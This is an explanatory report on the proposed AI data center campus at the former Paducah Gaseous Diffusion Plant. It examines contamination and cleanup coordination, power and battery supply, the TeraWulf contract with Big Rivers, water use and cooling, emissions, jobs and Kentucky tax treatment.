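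People on the campus would also work near DOE's cylinders of DUF6. Radiation from the cylinders falls with distance, so it would matter much less on the western land than on Parcel A. A fire that burst several cylinders is a more serious danger, because it could send hydrogen fluoride across the site. Such an accident is unlikely, but the campus will need alarms, shelter and evacuation routes planned jointly with DOE.

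If the prevailing wind holds, demolition dust should blow away from the campus more often than toward it. Dust from building the campus could reach the cleanup's air monitors, and DOE would have to work out whether a high reading came from its own demolition or from Brookfield's construction. Taking air samples for a year before construction would make that easier.

The Department of Energy (DOE) and General Matter agreed to coordinate in good faith so that neither seriously harms the other's operations. That standard may be too vague for the campus. A data center runs day and night, and its operator could argue that almost any power cut or closed road is a serious disruption. The campus lease should specify how much notice DOE must give and what work it may do without the tenant's consent.

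### DOE's case and the cautions

DOE calls the site "uniquely positioned" for the project because it has transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections and available land. The Paducah American Energy Hub calls it "industrial-ready." These are good reasons to build near the old plant, but they do not concern the condition of the soil. Much of the parcel is or recently was recreational land, and DOE is offering it without preparing the ground. The partners say detailed environmental studies are still under way.

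A data center arguably suits this kind of land because it doesn't need groundwater, most of its staff work indoors, and concrete would cover much of the soil. In its *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Draft Environmental Assessment* (2015), the Department of Energy (DOE) also committed to going ahead with the cleanup whatever it does with the land. None of the known hazards looks impossible to manage, as long as the campus avoids the main sources of contamination and leaves DOE room to carry out the cleanup.

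Byron Gary, a senior attorney at the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental and public health group, told the Associated Press that any plan to develop the contaminated site or withdraw water from beneath it must be carried out carefully. He did not call for DOE to abandon the project. His group also wants to make sure DOE does not get around environmental laws by bypassing the permitting process.

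The reviews so far give some support to that second concern. DOE cites a 2015 assessment in support of leasing the site. The draft of that assessment used a 500,000-square-foot building as its example of industrial construction. That is about 11.5 acres of floor space, while the campus would occupy 600 acres of land. The 2026 assessment for Parcel A is more detailed, but General Matter prepared it, under DOE's direction and independent evaluation. It is dated the day after DOE announced the campus, yet its section on foreseeable future projects covers only General Matter's own enrichment plant. To fill that gap, Brookfield's construction review would have to consider the campus, both enrichment plants and the demolition together.

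## What the old plant's power lines and waterworks can do for the campus

DOE and the partners say the old plant's power lines and water supply will let them start work on the campus sooner. Paducah's mayor, George Bray, told Niemeyer that "all the infrastructure around that power is still available." That is less true now than when the plant closed in 2013, because DOE and the neighboring utilities have since reconnected, rebuilt and scaled down parts of the system.

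### What is left of the power system

The site once had four switchyards that could handle up to 3,000 MW, according to the Department of Energy (DOE). A switchyard is a fenced outdoor area where high-voltage lines meet. It contains circuit breakers, which cut off a faulty line, and usually transformers, which lower the voltage. DOE decided that the closed plant did not need so much equipment and set out to reduce the site's energy use and utility costs.

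In 2019, DOE's power contracts with TVA and Electric Energy, Incorporated, the owner of the Joppa power station, were expiring. DOE proposed that TVA build a new substation to supply the cleanup with up to 40 MW (Department of Energy, 2019). Forty megawatts is about 2% of what the campus could draw.

In January 2020 DOE cleared a plan to disconnect two of the three Electric Energy lines that ended at one of the switchyards. Electric Energy would connect them to Kentucky Utilities lines, according to DOE's *CX 451.1a-058* (2020). They would then bypass the old plant and serve the regional grid.

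Other equipment nearby may be in better condition. The Department of Energy's *CX-270709* (2023) covers rebuilding six 161-kilovolt lines that run from a switchyard at Joppa, across the Ohio River, to TVA's Shawnee power station and a substation at Grahamville. The Joppa switchyard belongs to GridLiance, a transmission company that NextEra bought in 2021, so one of the partners already owns part of the local grid.

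A rough calculation shows why NextEra still plans to upgrade the lines. The most power that a standard three-phase line can carry is:

Power = √3 × voltage × current

If each 161-kilovolt line could carry 1,200 amps, a round number for illustration, its limit would be about 335 MW, and six lines could carry 2,008 MW. But grid operators have to keep the system running when any one line fails, and the remaining five could carry only 1,673 MW, less than the campus's maximum of 1,800 MW. The lines also carry power for other customers. Raising the voltage would help, since a 345-kilovolt line carries more than twice as much power at the same current.

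The power line routes may be worth more than the old equipment. Getting permission for a new line across private land can take years, and rebuilding a line in an existing corridor is usually easier. The partners have not published an assessment of the switchyards or said which ones they would reuse.

They also need agreements with the utilities that own the lines. Nuclear News' *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* (2025) reported that DOE required bidders to secure these themselves. Engineers first simulate the grid with the new load and power station connected, then list the upgrades needed to prevent overloads. This could be complicated at Paducah because the old plant bought power from TVA and Electric Energy, while the campus would buy it through Jackson Purchase and Big Rivers. Big Rivers belongs to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid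 and wholesale power market across much of the central United States, but TVA runs its own system.

### Lines without power stations

The old plant's power lines are useful to the campus only if power stations can supply them. The plant could draw 3 GW because utilities built power stations to supply it, but that generation is no longer available to the site. Joppa closed in 2022. Shawnee still has nine coal-fired units that can generate more than 1,100 MW in total, according to TVA, but TVA uses them to supply its own customers. Even if TVA sold all of Shawnee's output to the campus, the campus would be about 700 MW short of its maximum demand.

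The campus therefore needs new generation, and only 2 GW of NextEra's promised 4.6 GW would provide any. The rest is batteries.

How long the batteries could run depends on how much energy they hold, which the partners have not disclosed. Large grid batteries often last about four hours at full power. In that case, the Paducah batteries would hold 2.6 × 4 = 10.4 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the whole campus at 1.8 GW for 5.8 hours. Other durations give different results:

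| Duration at full power | Energy stored (gigawatt-hours) | Time it could run a 1.8 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5.2 | 2.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 10.4 | 5.8 hours |
| 8 hours | 20.8 | 11.6 hours |

These figures ignore losses. Batteries typically return about 85% of the energy that goes into them, so fully charging a four-hour system would require about 12.2 gigawatt-hours. If the campus were running at its maximum, the gas-fired station would have only 200 MW to spare, and charging would take about 61 hours.

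The batteries would be more useful for short emergencies and daily peaks. If the station consisted of two 1,000 MW units and one failed, the campus would be 800 MW short, and fully charged four-hour batteries could cover the shortfall for 13 hours. Repairs or maintenance lasting several weeks would require power from the grid.

DOE and the partners also say the project will produce more electricity than the campus needs and send the surplus to the grid. With the 2 GW station at full output and the campus drawing its maximum of 1.8 GW, the surplus would be 200 MW, or 10% of the station's capacity. But if the station ran at full power 90% of the time and the campus always drew 1.8 GW, there would be no net surplus over a year, because the station would generate 15.8 terawatt-hours and the campus would use the same amount. The campus will probably draw less than its maximum most of the time,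 which would leave a surplus, but the partners have not published an hourly forecast.

### What would supply the campus from 2028 to 2032

NextEra Energy promises that new supply will meet the campus's needs as they grow, but batteries are the only new resource on the schedule before 2032.

If the campus's demand rose steadily from zero at the start of 2028 to 1,800 MW at the start of 2032, it would average 900 MW, and the campus would use about 32 terawatt-hours from other power stations over those four years. Slower growth would reduce that total, and a delay in opening the gas-fired station would increase it.

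Big Rivers could not supply that much power itself. It has 1,114 MW of capacity, of which it owns only 936 MW, and its three member cooperatives already rely on that capacity to serve more than 120,000 homes, farms and businesses.

The power would most likely come from the MISO market, where Big Rivers is already arranging to buy power for another data center, TeraWulf's 482 MW project in Hancock County. At full size, the two data centers could draw 2,282 MW, more than twice Big Rivers' total capacity. MISO's members have many power stations, but demand from data centers is growing across the region. Relying on the market would also mean that the project was not keeping its promise to bring its own power during those years.

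Batteries could make the gap easier to manage, and the partners plan to use them to avoid straining the grid when local demand peaks. If the campus drew 900 MW, four-hour batteries could run it through a four-hour evening peak and still be about two-thirds full. Recharging them from empty in 12 hours overnight would take about 1,000 MW on top of the campus's 900 MW, so the grid would need plenty of spare power at night.

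NextEra might also be able to start part of the gas-fired station early, although the partners have not proposed this. Efficient gas-fired stations usually use a combined cycle, in which hot exhaust from a gas turbine makes steam for a second turbine. A builder can install the gas turbines first and run them alone while it finishes the steam equipment, but they burn more fuel per unit of electricity that way.

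Judging by another Kentucky project, 2032 seems a reasonable date for the full station. In October 2026 the utility Kentucky Power was preparing to ask the state to approve a gas-fired plant that would serve a data center in eastern Kentucky and be running by 2031 (Tate, 2026, *Kentucky Power to ask state regulator to approve new gas plant*). Demand from data centers has driven up the price of gas turbines, according to Niemeyer.

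### Who has promised to pay

The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a commitment that data centers will pay for the power and infrastructure they need, so that other customers don't have to. John Ketchum, NextEra's chief executive, promised "not a dollar of added cost on an existing customer's electric bill." Kentucky Living's *Storied site gains modern mission* reports that Don Gulley, who runs Big Rivers, has three principles for serving data centers: protect existing customers, add value for the member cooperatives and find a long-term way to keep the supply reliable.

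These promises will protect customers only if the partners write them into the power agreement. The Kentucky Public Service Commission has to approve that agreement, and it can reject rates that are not fair, just and reasonable. No Paducah filing was known as of early December 2026. NextEra's gas-fired station would probably also need a construction certificate from a separate state board that reviews stations selling wholesale power at unregulated rates.

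On August 6, 2026, Governor Andy Beshear also ordered data center developers to submit energy plans explaining where their power will come from and how they will protect residential customers. Some experts questioned how enforceable the order was without a specific state law behind it (Niemeyer, 2026, *A data center developer says it is committing to Beshear's data center*).

### The TeraWulf contract

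Big Rivers' contract with TeraWulf is the best guide to what the Paducah partners may propose. The AI company Anthropic has agreed to lease TeraWulf's data center for 20 years. The contract puts most of the direct costs on TeraWulf. According to Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026) and TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026), its main terms are:

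- Big Rivers buys all the power for the data center from the MISO market, and TeraWulf pays whatever it costs. None of Big Rivers' own generation serves the site.
- TeraWulf pays for any transmission upgrades needed to serve it.
- The contract runs for 15 years, with five-year extensions. For the first six, TeraWulf must pay for 482 MW of capacity even if it uses less.
- TeraWulf must provide security worth twice its highest expected monthly bill, and further security or prepayment for the generating capacity that Big Rivers reserves for it each year. If its unpaid bills exceed the monthly security, Big Rivers can bill it daily.
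- In a severe grid emergency, Big Rivers can cut TeraWulf's power before that of homes and farms.

TeraWulf also pays extra charges, called adders, to Big Rivers and the local cooperative, Kenergy. Big Rivers expects its adder to bring in more than $15 million a year at first, on top of more than $10 million for the use of its transmission lines. Once Big Rivers has earned a set margin, 60% of any further margin pays down costs that customers would otherwise cover, and 40% goes to customers as bill credits.

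TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity to raise about $7 million a year. That implies an annual power bill of about $233 million, or 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour if it uses 482 MW around the clock. The table scales these figures up to the Paducah campus:

| | TeraWulf, 482 MW | Same rates at 1,800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Big Rivers' adder | Over $15 million a year | Over $56 million a year |
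| Local cooperative's adder | Over $1 million a year | Over $3.7 million a year |
| Transmission charge | Over $10 million a year | Over $37 million a year |
| Total power bill | About $233 million a year | About $870 million a year |
| Security worth two average monthly bills | About $39 million | About $145 million |

The Paducah partners may negotiate different rates, and some of the transmission money could go to other companies that own the lines. But the table shows how much the cooperatives stand to gain from a customer this large and how much they could lose if it stopped paying.

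The Kentucky Public Service Commission opened the review in May, four weeks after Big Rivers filed the contract (*Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation*, 2026). It suspended the contract for up to five months while it investigated. Commission staff and the state attorney general sent Big Rivers written questions. The commission also held a public meeting in Hancock County, where residents raised concerns about electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water use (WEKU, 2026).

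The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the contract on August 21, 129 days after the filing, according to the docket in its *View Case Filings for* (2026). It also said that any later amendment would need its approval, and it told TeraWulf to submit its noise assessment and air modeling when they were finished. A Paducah case on the same timetable could easily be over before 2028, but the commission will probably have more questions about a plan that involves a new power station.

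The commission wrote in its order that the contract protects customers if the data center uses "substantially less" power than expected (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*). It also counted the local economic benefits in the contract's favor, but noted that the tax revenue was "not guaranteed."

### Why Paducah would be riskier for the cooperatives

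TeraWulf is reusing 482 MW of transmission capacity that Big Rivers already had at the smelter, and it relies on existing power stations. The Paducah campus could draw nearly four times as much power and needs a new station that might run for 30 years or more.

Much depends on how long each company commits itself. Suppose Big Rivers agreed to buy the gas-fired station's output for 20 years, but the campus had to pay for its full capacity for only six, as TeraWulf does. If the campus closed in its tenth year, Big Rivers would still have to pay for the power and resell it at the market price. At an assumed cost of $2,500 per kilowatt, a 2 GW station would cost $5 billion, or more than $40,000 for each of the 120,000 customers of Big Rivers' member cooperatives. Customers would be unlikely to lose close to that much, because the power would still have value, but even a small share would be a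 lot for a household.

Big Rivers lost large customers when the region's aluminum smelters left. Its members still owe money from that loss, and part of the margin from TeraWulf will go toward the debt. For Paducah, the safest arrangement would be for NextEra to sell the station's output to Big Rivers only for as long as Brookfield must pay for it. NextEra and its lenders would then bear the risk that the campus closes early.

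Fuel prices are another risk. An efficient combined-cycle station uses about 6.6 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour. Generating 15.8 terawatt-hours a year would take about 104 trillion BTU, so each $1 increase in the price of gas per million BTU would add about $104 million a year to the cost. TeraWulf pays the market price of power directly. The Paducah agreement would need a similar rule to keep fuel costs off other customers' bills.

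### Costs that a contract may not cover

Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council argues that other customers could pay more even if a data center covers all its own connection costs. A large new load can require upgrades far away on the regional grid. If the grid operator doesn't assign those costs to a particular data center, Gary told Niemeyer, "they end up being socialized across all ratepayers." He expects the same problem at Paducah.

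The objection holds for shared projects. MISO's peak demand is roughly 120 GW, so the campus would account for about 1.5% of it. If MISO divided the cost of an upgrade by share of demand, the campus would pay about 1.5% and everyone else would pay the rest, even if the campus had made the upgrade necessary. But MISO uses different rules for different kinds of upgrade, and some projects also benefit other customers by making the grid more reliable or giving them access to cheaper power. So it is too early to say how much of this cost would be added to local bills.

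Gary raised the question in the TeraWulf case on August 7 but did not ask the commission to approve or reject the contract. He also pointed out that neither TeraWulf nor Big Rivers had commissioned an independent economic analysis. Two weeks later, the commission approved the contract and required TeraWulf to pay for its own transmission upgrades, but it did not settle the concern about regional upgrades.

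The campus could also raise the market price of power, because it would compete with other buyers for supply in the years before the gas-fired station opens. If a utility bought all its power on the market, each increase of $1 per megawatt-hour would eventually add about $1 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Big Rivers generates much of its own power, so its customers' bills would rise less.

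The partners argue that their surplus power will help lower prices. Any effect would be slight, because 200 MW is less than 0.2% of MISO's peak demand. Local customers would benefit much more from adders and transmission charges like those in the TeraWulf contract, which could pay for some of the costs these customers now cover.

The commission may know more about these effects by the time it considers the Paducah agreement. On August 26, five days after approving the TeraWulf contract, it opened a wider investigation into why utility bills are rising, according to the Kentucky Resources Council's *Kentucky Public Service Commission Opens Investigation into Utility Affordability* (2026).

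### The waterworks

The Paducah American Energy Hub says the on-site works that treated river water for the old plant still exist, and the site still uses about 3 million gallons a day, which suggests that at least part of the works still operates. But the pumps, pipes and treatment equipment date back to the 1950s and may need repairs to return to their old output, and the partners have only said that they might use them.

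The partners say the project's expected water use, less than 5 million gallons a day, is less than 20% of the old plant's "historic use." They are comparing it with the 30 million gallons a day that the plant was designed to use, not with what it actually used, but the claim holds either way. Five million is 17% of the design figure and 19% of the 26 million that the site averaged in 2012.

Adding 5 million gallons a day to the site's current use would bring the total to 8 million. General Matter's enrichment plant would add to that, but the Ohio River has plenty of water. The partners estimate that their project would take less than 0.1% of the river's flow even at its historic low. Olmsted Dam, completed in 2018, has raised the river's minimum level nearby, which should help keep an intake under water during a drought.

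The harder question is whether the project can stay below 5 million gallons.

### How closed-loop cooling saves water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer becomes heat. Many older data centers remove that heat with cooling towers, as the old plant did. The campus's computers alone would produce roughly 1.2 GW of heat, and removing it with cooling towers would evaporate about 11 million gallons of water a day.

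Brookfield plans to use a closed loop instead. Liquid picks up heat from the computers, flows through pipes to outdoor radiators, cools as fans blow air over them, and returns to the computers. The same liquid circulates for years, so after the initial fill the operator only has to replace small losses from leaks and maintenance.

Energy Secretary Wright said the data center's water consumption would be "equal to a McDonald's," as quoted in WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed*. That estimate may be a little low for a 600-acre campus with hundreds of employees, but a closed loop should keep water use far below 5 million gallons a day.

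Cooling with radiators saves water but uses more electricity. Radiators can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, so on hot days the campus may need chillers, which work like large refrigerators. The fans also make noise, which Brookfield plans to model before construction.

### The gas-fired station's water

If the data center uses so little, nearly all of the 5 million gallons must be for the gas-fired station. A combined-cycle station has to cool the steam from its second turbine back into water. With ordinary cooling towers, it typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. At full output for a day, a 2 GW station would therefore evaporate:

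2,000 MW × 24 hours × 200 gallons = 9.6 million gallons

That is almost twice the promised total, even without counting blowdown, the water drained from the towers. With blowdown, the station might take about 12 million gallons a day from the river.

To keep evaporation to 5 million gallons, a station with ordinary towers could run at an average of only 1,042 MW, or 52% of its capacity. That would not be enough to supply the campus at full load. So either the promise assumes a much lower average output, or NextEra has another cooling design in mind:

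| Cooling design | Water needed at full output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooling towers | About 9.6 million gallons a day evaporated, plus blowdown | Breaks the promise |
| Air-cooled condenser | Very little | Higher cost and less power on hot days |
| Combination of the two | Somewhere in between | More equipment to build and maintain |
| River water used once and returned | Hundreds of millions of gallons a day withdrawn | Warms the river and can kill fish at the intake |

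NextEra could also use gas turbines without a steam turbine, which would need little water but burn much more gas. Because the station must run almost constantly, an air-cooled condenser or a combination of the two designs looks more plausible.

Air cooling would also reduce the power station's output in hot weather, because an air-cooled condenser works less well then. Gas turbines lose power in the heat too, since hot air is thinner. If the station lost 10% of its output on a summer afternoon, the 200 MW loss would use up its entire margin over the campus's maximum demand. The campus might then need its batteries or the grid just as other customers were turning up their air conditioners.

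The partners made the 5-million-gallon promise before choosing a water supply for the station or publishing a cooling design. They have not said whether "use" means water taken from the river or water that evaporates, or whether the limit applies every day or as an annual average. A daily limit in a state permit would settle these questions and make the promise enforceable.

### What would go back into the creeks and river

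A power station or data center that releases wastewater into a stream needs a discharge permit under the federal Clean Water Act, which Kentucky administers. The permit can limit temperature, chemicals and the amount released, and it requires the operator to test the water.

If the gas-fired station uses cooling towers, its main discharge would be blowdown. This water would be several times saltier than the river and would contain chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. The old plant's cooling water carried enough chromium to kill parts of Little Bayou Creek. Modern permits would prevent a discharge like that, and newer treatment chemicals are generally less harmful.

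The campus would have little routine wastewater from cooling. But closed cooling loops usually contain corrosion inhibitors and sometimes antifreeze, so operators draining one would need to collect the liquid and treat it or take it elsewhere instead of releasing it into a ditch. Containment around the pipes and tanks would also stop a large leak from reaching a creek or soaking into the ground, where it could affect the contaminated groundwater plumes.

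### What the gas-fired station would put into the air

Burning natural gas produces carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and some fine particles. The partners have not published emissions estimates, but typical rates give a rough idea.

An efficient combined-cycle station emits about 0.36 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the Paducah station would emit about 5.7 million tons a year if it generated 15.8 terawatt-hours. A coal-fired station the size of neighboring Shawnee, running at half its capacity, would emit about 5 million tons a year and generate less than a third as much electricity. Gas therefore emits much less carbon dioxide than coal per unit of electricity, but this station would meet new demand, and the partners have not proposed to close Shawnee or any other coal-fired station in exchange. Gas wells and pipelines would also leak methane, a strong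 greenhouse gas.

Nitrogen oxides matter more to the neighbors because they irritate the lungs and help form smog. Good modern controls inject ammonia into the exhaust and pass the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The station might emit about 350 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year with those controls, and could emit several times as much without the catalyst.

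Either amount would make the station a major source of pollution under the federal Clean Air Act, and NextEra would need an air permit before starting construction. To get it, NextEra would have to use the best available pollution controls and model how the station's emissions would combine with those of existing sources such as Shawnee. The permit would also have to cover start-ups, when the catalyst is too cold to work well.

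The campus may also produce emissions on site. Data centers commonly keep diesel generators for power failures and test them regularly, and people in Hancock County objected to the backup generators planned there. At Paducah, the batteries could provide much of the backup power, but only for a few hours. Brookfield has not said whether the campus would also have diesel generators, or how many. Before 2032, most of the emissions from powering the campus would come from power stations elsewhere on the grid.

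## Jobs, taxes and the argument in McCracken County

The enrichment plant employed about 2,500 people in 1978 and about 1,100 when it stopped enriching uranium in 2013. The closure ended 60 years of well-paid enrichment work, and local leaders then debated for years what to do with the plant's infrastructure, as Niemeyer reported.

Cleanup work offset some of the job losses from the plant's closure. It now employs about 1,400 people, more than the plant did just before it closed. But some of those jobs existed before the closure, and all of them depend on money from Congress.

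The partners expect the campus and its power supply to create about 8,000 construction jobs and more than 600 permanent ones. The two enrichment companies have promised another 380 permanent jobs, with 140 at General Matter, according to New Kentucky Home (2025), the state's business recruitment site, and 240 at Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), according to New Kentucky Home (2026). The three projects would together create about 980 permanent jobs, fewer than the cleanup employs. If all three go ahead and the cleanup keeps its present staff, about 2,380 people will work on or beside the site, almost as many as in 1978.

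### What the 8,000 and the 600 count

Both figures cover the data center and the power supply together. The partners have not published the method behind them, a breakdown by year or employer, or the share of jobs that would go to local people. NextEra's project page gives only "thousands" of construction jobs and "hundreds" of long-term positions. In August the Department of Energy added the two figures in a headline as "8,600 Jobs," although most construction jobs will have ended by the time all the permanent staff are at work.

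The 8,000 figure could mean the peak number of workers on site or the total job-years, where one person working for five years counts as five. Over five years of construction, 8,000 job-years would be an average of only 1,600 workers.

The budget suggests that the figure is a headcount. Suppose 15% of the $30 billion for construction pays for labor on site, and each worker costs $150,000 a year including benefits. The project would then need:

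$30 billion × 0.15 ÷ $150,000 = 30,000 job-years

That is an average of 6,000 workers for five years, which fits a peak of about 8,000. Both inputs are assumptions, but labor would have to be an implausibly small share of the budget for the project to need only 8,000 job-years.

Many of the builders would have to come from elsewhere. McCracken County has about 68,000 residents, including children and retired people, so 8,000 workers would equal 12% of its population. Newcomers would spend money in local shops and restaurants, but they would also compete with residents for rentals and take much of their pay home with them.

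The promise of 600 permanent jobs looks realistic. TeraWulf expects about 200 at its 482 MW data center in Hancock County, and at the same rate the 1,800 MW Paducah campus would employ about 750 people. The partners are promising somewhat fewer, even though their figure includes the staff of the gas-fired station, perhaps several dozen people. They have not said whether it also includes employees of the companies that rent the computers, or contractors such as guards and cleaners.

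### Few jobs for the money

Dividing $100 billion by 600 jobs gives about $167 million a job. Most of that money would buy computers made elsewhere, so it may be fairer to count only the 30% for construction, which gives $50 million a job. Either way, the enrichment projects would employ far more people for each dollar:

| Project | Investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
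| Campus and power supply, all spending | $100 billion | 600 | $167 million |
| Campus and power supply, construction only | $30 billion | 600 | $50 million |
| General Matter | $1.5 billion | 140 | $10.7 million |
| GLE | $1.76 billion | 240 | $7.3 million |

With so few jobs per dollar, the size of the investment is a poor guide to how many residents will find work at the campus. The low ratio does not make the campus a bad deal for the county, which is not paying for it.

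In Hancock County, a data center is replacing an aluminum smelter. Century Aluminum closed the smelter in 2022 and laid off more than 600 people in a county of about 9,000. Mike Baker, who directs the local industrial foundation, told Niemeyer that he had hoped for a manufacturer and that the data center's 200 or so jobs would not make up for the loss. He still supports it for the tax revenue and because he thinks an old smelter is a better place for a data center than farmland. Paducah's position is slightly different because its enrichment jobs disappeared 13 years ago and the campus would probably stand on woodland, so it would not take the place of an employer.

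In August 2026 the PBS NewsHour correspondent Lisa Desjardins said in OPB's *Data center backlash* that data centers create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and in 2024 its legislature's audit commission found that most of the economic benefit came during construction. A typical large data center building there had about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it opened, a ratio of 30 to 1. The ratio at Paducah would be about 13 to 1.

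Virginia's results may not carry over to Paducah. Northern Virginia has so many data centers that builders can move from one to the next for years, and specialist suppliers have settled nearby. McCracken County would have one very large campus. If no others followed, most of the construction work would end around 2032. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group critical of the state's tax breaks, points out that employment also depends on the type of data center. One that rents space to many customers needs different staff from one that a single technology company runs for itself.

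### Four employers after the same electricians

The campus, General Matter, GLE and the cleanup will all need electricians, pipefitters, welders and crane operators at about the same time. General Matter plans to enrich uranium by 2030, so most of its construction should fall in the next three years. Brookfield would be building the campus in those years, and DOE could begin demolishing the process buildings soon afterward.

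Training more local people will help only partly. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts in 2027 will qualify as construction of the campus is ending. Apprentices work while they learn, and many could get their first jobs in the trade on the campus. But the partners will have to find most of their fully qualified workers in other counties and states, where other data centers are also hiring.

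The competition should raise pay for people who already have these skills, but it could hurt the cleanup. Congress sets the cleanup's budget each year, so if wages rise, the same money pays for less work. If each of the 1,400 cleanup workers costs $150,000 a year and DOE's contractors have to raise pay by 10% to keep them, the cleanup would cost $21 million more a year, about 5% of the roughly $436 million a year it may need.

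Small local firms would face the same problem but have no federal budget to draw on. A homeowner who needs a new fuse box might wait longer for an electrician and pay more.

One advantage of the cleanup as an employer is that it may last until 2065, long enough for a whole career, while a builder on the campus can expect a few years of work. A joint hiring plan could move workers from the campus to demolition as construction slows down, but neither DOE nor the partners have announced one.

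### Who can tax a private campus on federal land

DOE pays no ordinary property tax on the site, but a company that leases part of it is not automatically exempt. Kentucky's statute *Assessment of possessory interest in tax-exempt real or personal property* requires a for-profit business that leases exempt property to pay state and local tax on its lease, at the same rates as other property owners. A revised version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 keeps that rule. Buildings and equipment that Brookfield owns would be taxable as private property unless another exemption applies.

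Greater Paducah Economic Development's *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026) compares the $100 billion investment with the value of all existing property in McCracken County, about $7 billion. County Judge-Executive Craig Clymer, the county's top elected official, predicted that the new revenue would let the county keep cutting taxes while improving services.

The comparison exaggerates the likely gain. The partners would spend the $100 billion over 20 years, and computers lose value quickly, so the county could never tax $100 billion of property at one time.

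A smaller base would still greatly change the county's finances. If local property taxes totaled 1% of value, a round number for illustration, existing property would yield about $70 million a year, and each additional $1 billion of taxable property would add $10 million.

An industry estimate gives another way to gauge the amount. NetChoice's *Kentucky Statewide Data Center Report* (2026) puts local tax revenue from a 400 MW data center in western Kentucky at $338 million over 12 years, of which $183 million would go to schools. The average is about $28 million a year. Scaling this up to Paducah gives very different answers depending on the method:

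- **By power demand:** 1,800 MW is 4.5 times as large, which gives about $127 million a year.
- **By investment:** $100 billion is 25 times NetChoice's $4 billion, which gives about $704 million a year.

The first is the better guide. NetChoice's example costs $10 million per megawatt, while the Paducah project would cost about $56 million per megawatt, or $17 million without the computing equipment. NetChoice therefore seems to have left out most of the cost of servers. NetChoice is a trade group for technology companies and has an interest in showing that data centers pay well, so even $127 million may be optimistic.

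Lower state aid would offset part of the schools' share. Kentucky's main school funding formula is based on each district raising 30 cents for every $100 of taxable property, and state aid is reduced by that amount. Another $1 billion of taxable property would reduce a district's basic state aid by about $3 million a year, or eliminate it if the district receives less than that.

### How the property tax could shrink

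Two legal routes could take much of this property off the local tax rolls, according to News From The States.

Industrial revenue bonds are the more familiar route. A county or city issues bonds to finance a building, takes legal title to it and leases it to the company, which repays the bonds. The building is exempt from property tax because a government owns it, and the Kentucky Legislature exempts the company's lease from local tax as well. The company often agrees to make payments instead, in an amount negotiated with local officials. Jason Bailey and Pam Thomas of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy have warned that developers could use these bonds to avoid local property taxes. A bond proposal would probably decide how much the county and its schools received.

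The other route is to classify a data center as a manufacturer. Kentucky exempts manufacturing machinery from local property tax. Mark Sommer, a tax lawyer at FBT Gibbons, argues that an AI data center turns data into a digital product, much as a factory turns raw materials into goods. He points out in *Why Data Centers May Qualify for Kentucky's Manufacturing Tax Exemptions* that a process can count as manufacturing even if it does not chemically change its components. He also relies on existing tax breaks for cryptocurrency mining.

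Sommer is writing for developers, and his argument is not settled law. If it succeeded, the servers, which could be the most valuable property on the campus, would be free of local property tax, but the buildings and the lease would still be taxable.

### The state's sales tax exemption

Kentucky has already exempted large data centers from another tax, the state's 6% sales tax on equipment. The legislature passed the exemption for Louisville in 2024 and extended it to smaller counties in 2025. Mondaq's *Kentucky Vastly Expands Data Center Tax Incentives* lists McCracken among the counties where a $100 million investment qualifies. The exemption lasts 50 years for investments of at least $450 million, a threshold the campus would exceed many times over. Owners, operators and tenants can all use it, so it would still apply if Brookfield's customers bought their own servers.

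If the exemption covered all $70 billion of computing equipment, the tax forgone would be:

$70 billion × 0.06 = $4.2 billion

That is $7 million for each permanent job, or $210 million a year over 20 years. The state would lose that much only if Brookfield would have built at Paducah without the exemption. Leddy reports in *Multistate Monitor* that at least 38 states offer data centers some kind of tax incentive. Kentucky might therefore have lost the project if it had offered nothing. But few places have Paducah's land and power lines, which gave the state some bargaining power. Leddy adds that a growing number of states paused or cut their incentives in 2026, while Kentucky had just expanded its own.

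Sommer would put the cost lower. In FBT Gibbons' *Kentucky’s Data Center Tax Incentive*, he argues that a data center's first set of equipment could already be exempt as manufacturing machinery, so the new law matters mainly for replacements. If half of the $70 billion went to replacements, Kentucky would forgo $2.1 billion in tax because of the new law.

The Kentucky Legislature's *Purposes* lists new jobs and new tax revenue among the aims of the exemption. But lawmakers set no minimum for jobs or payroll and did not require an economic study, as Sommer notes. A company must meet only the investment target. If it doesn't meet it within five years of its agreement with the state, it loses the exemption and has to pay the tax, according to the Kentucky Legislature. The state must post online the names of companies it has preliminarily approved. Brookfield had not announced an application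 by early December 2026.

Greater Paducah Economic Development also expects revenue from taxes on the campus's electricity. Customers pay a 6% state sales tax and a 3% tax for local schools. At TeraWulf's rates, the campus's power bill would be about $870 million a year at full size, so the school tax would raise about $26 million a year. That would be one of the more dependable sources of local money because it does not fall as the servers age. It could shrink if data centers won the energy tax breaks that manufacturers get.

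The main taxes compare as follows, with an assumed rate of 1% for both property and payroll tax:

| Tax | Main recipients | Possible size | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax on buildings | Schools, county and other local districts | $10 million a year per $1 billion of value | Industrial revenue bonds |
| Property tax on servers | The same | The same rate, but the value falls quickly | Treatment as manufacturing machinery |
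| School tax on electricity | Schools | About $26 million a year at full size | Lower power use or a manufacturer's exemption |
| Payroll tax on permanent staff | Local government | About $540,000 a year if 600 people earn $90,000 each | Fewer or lower-paid jobs |
| Sales tax on equipment | State | None | Already exempt if the state approves the project |

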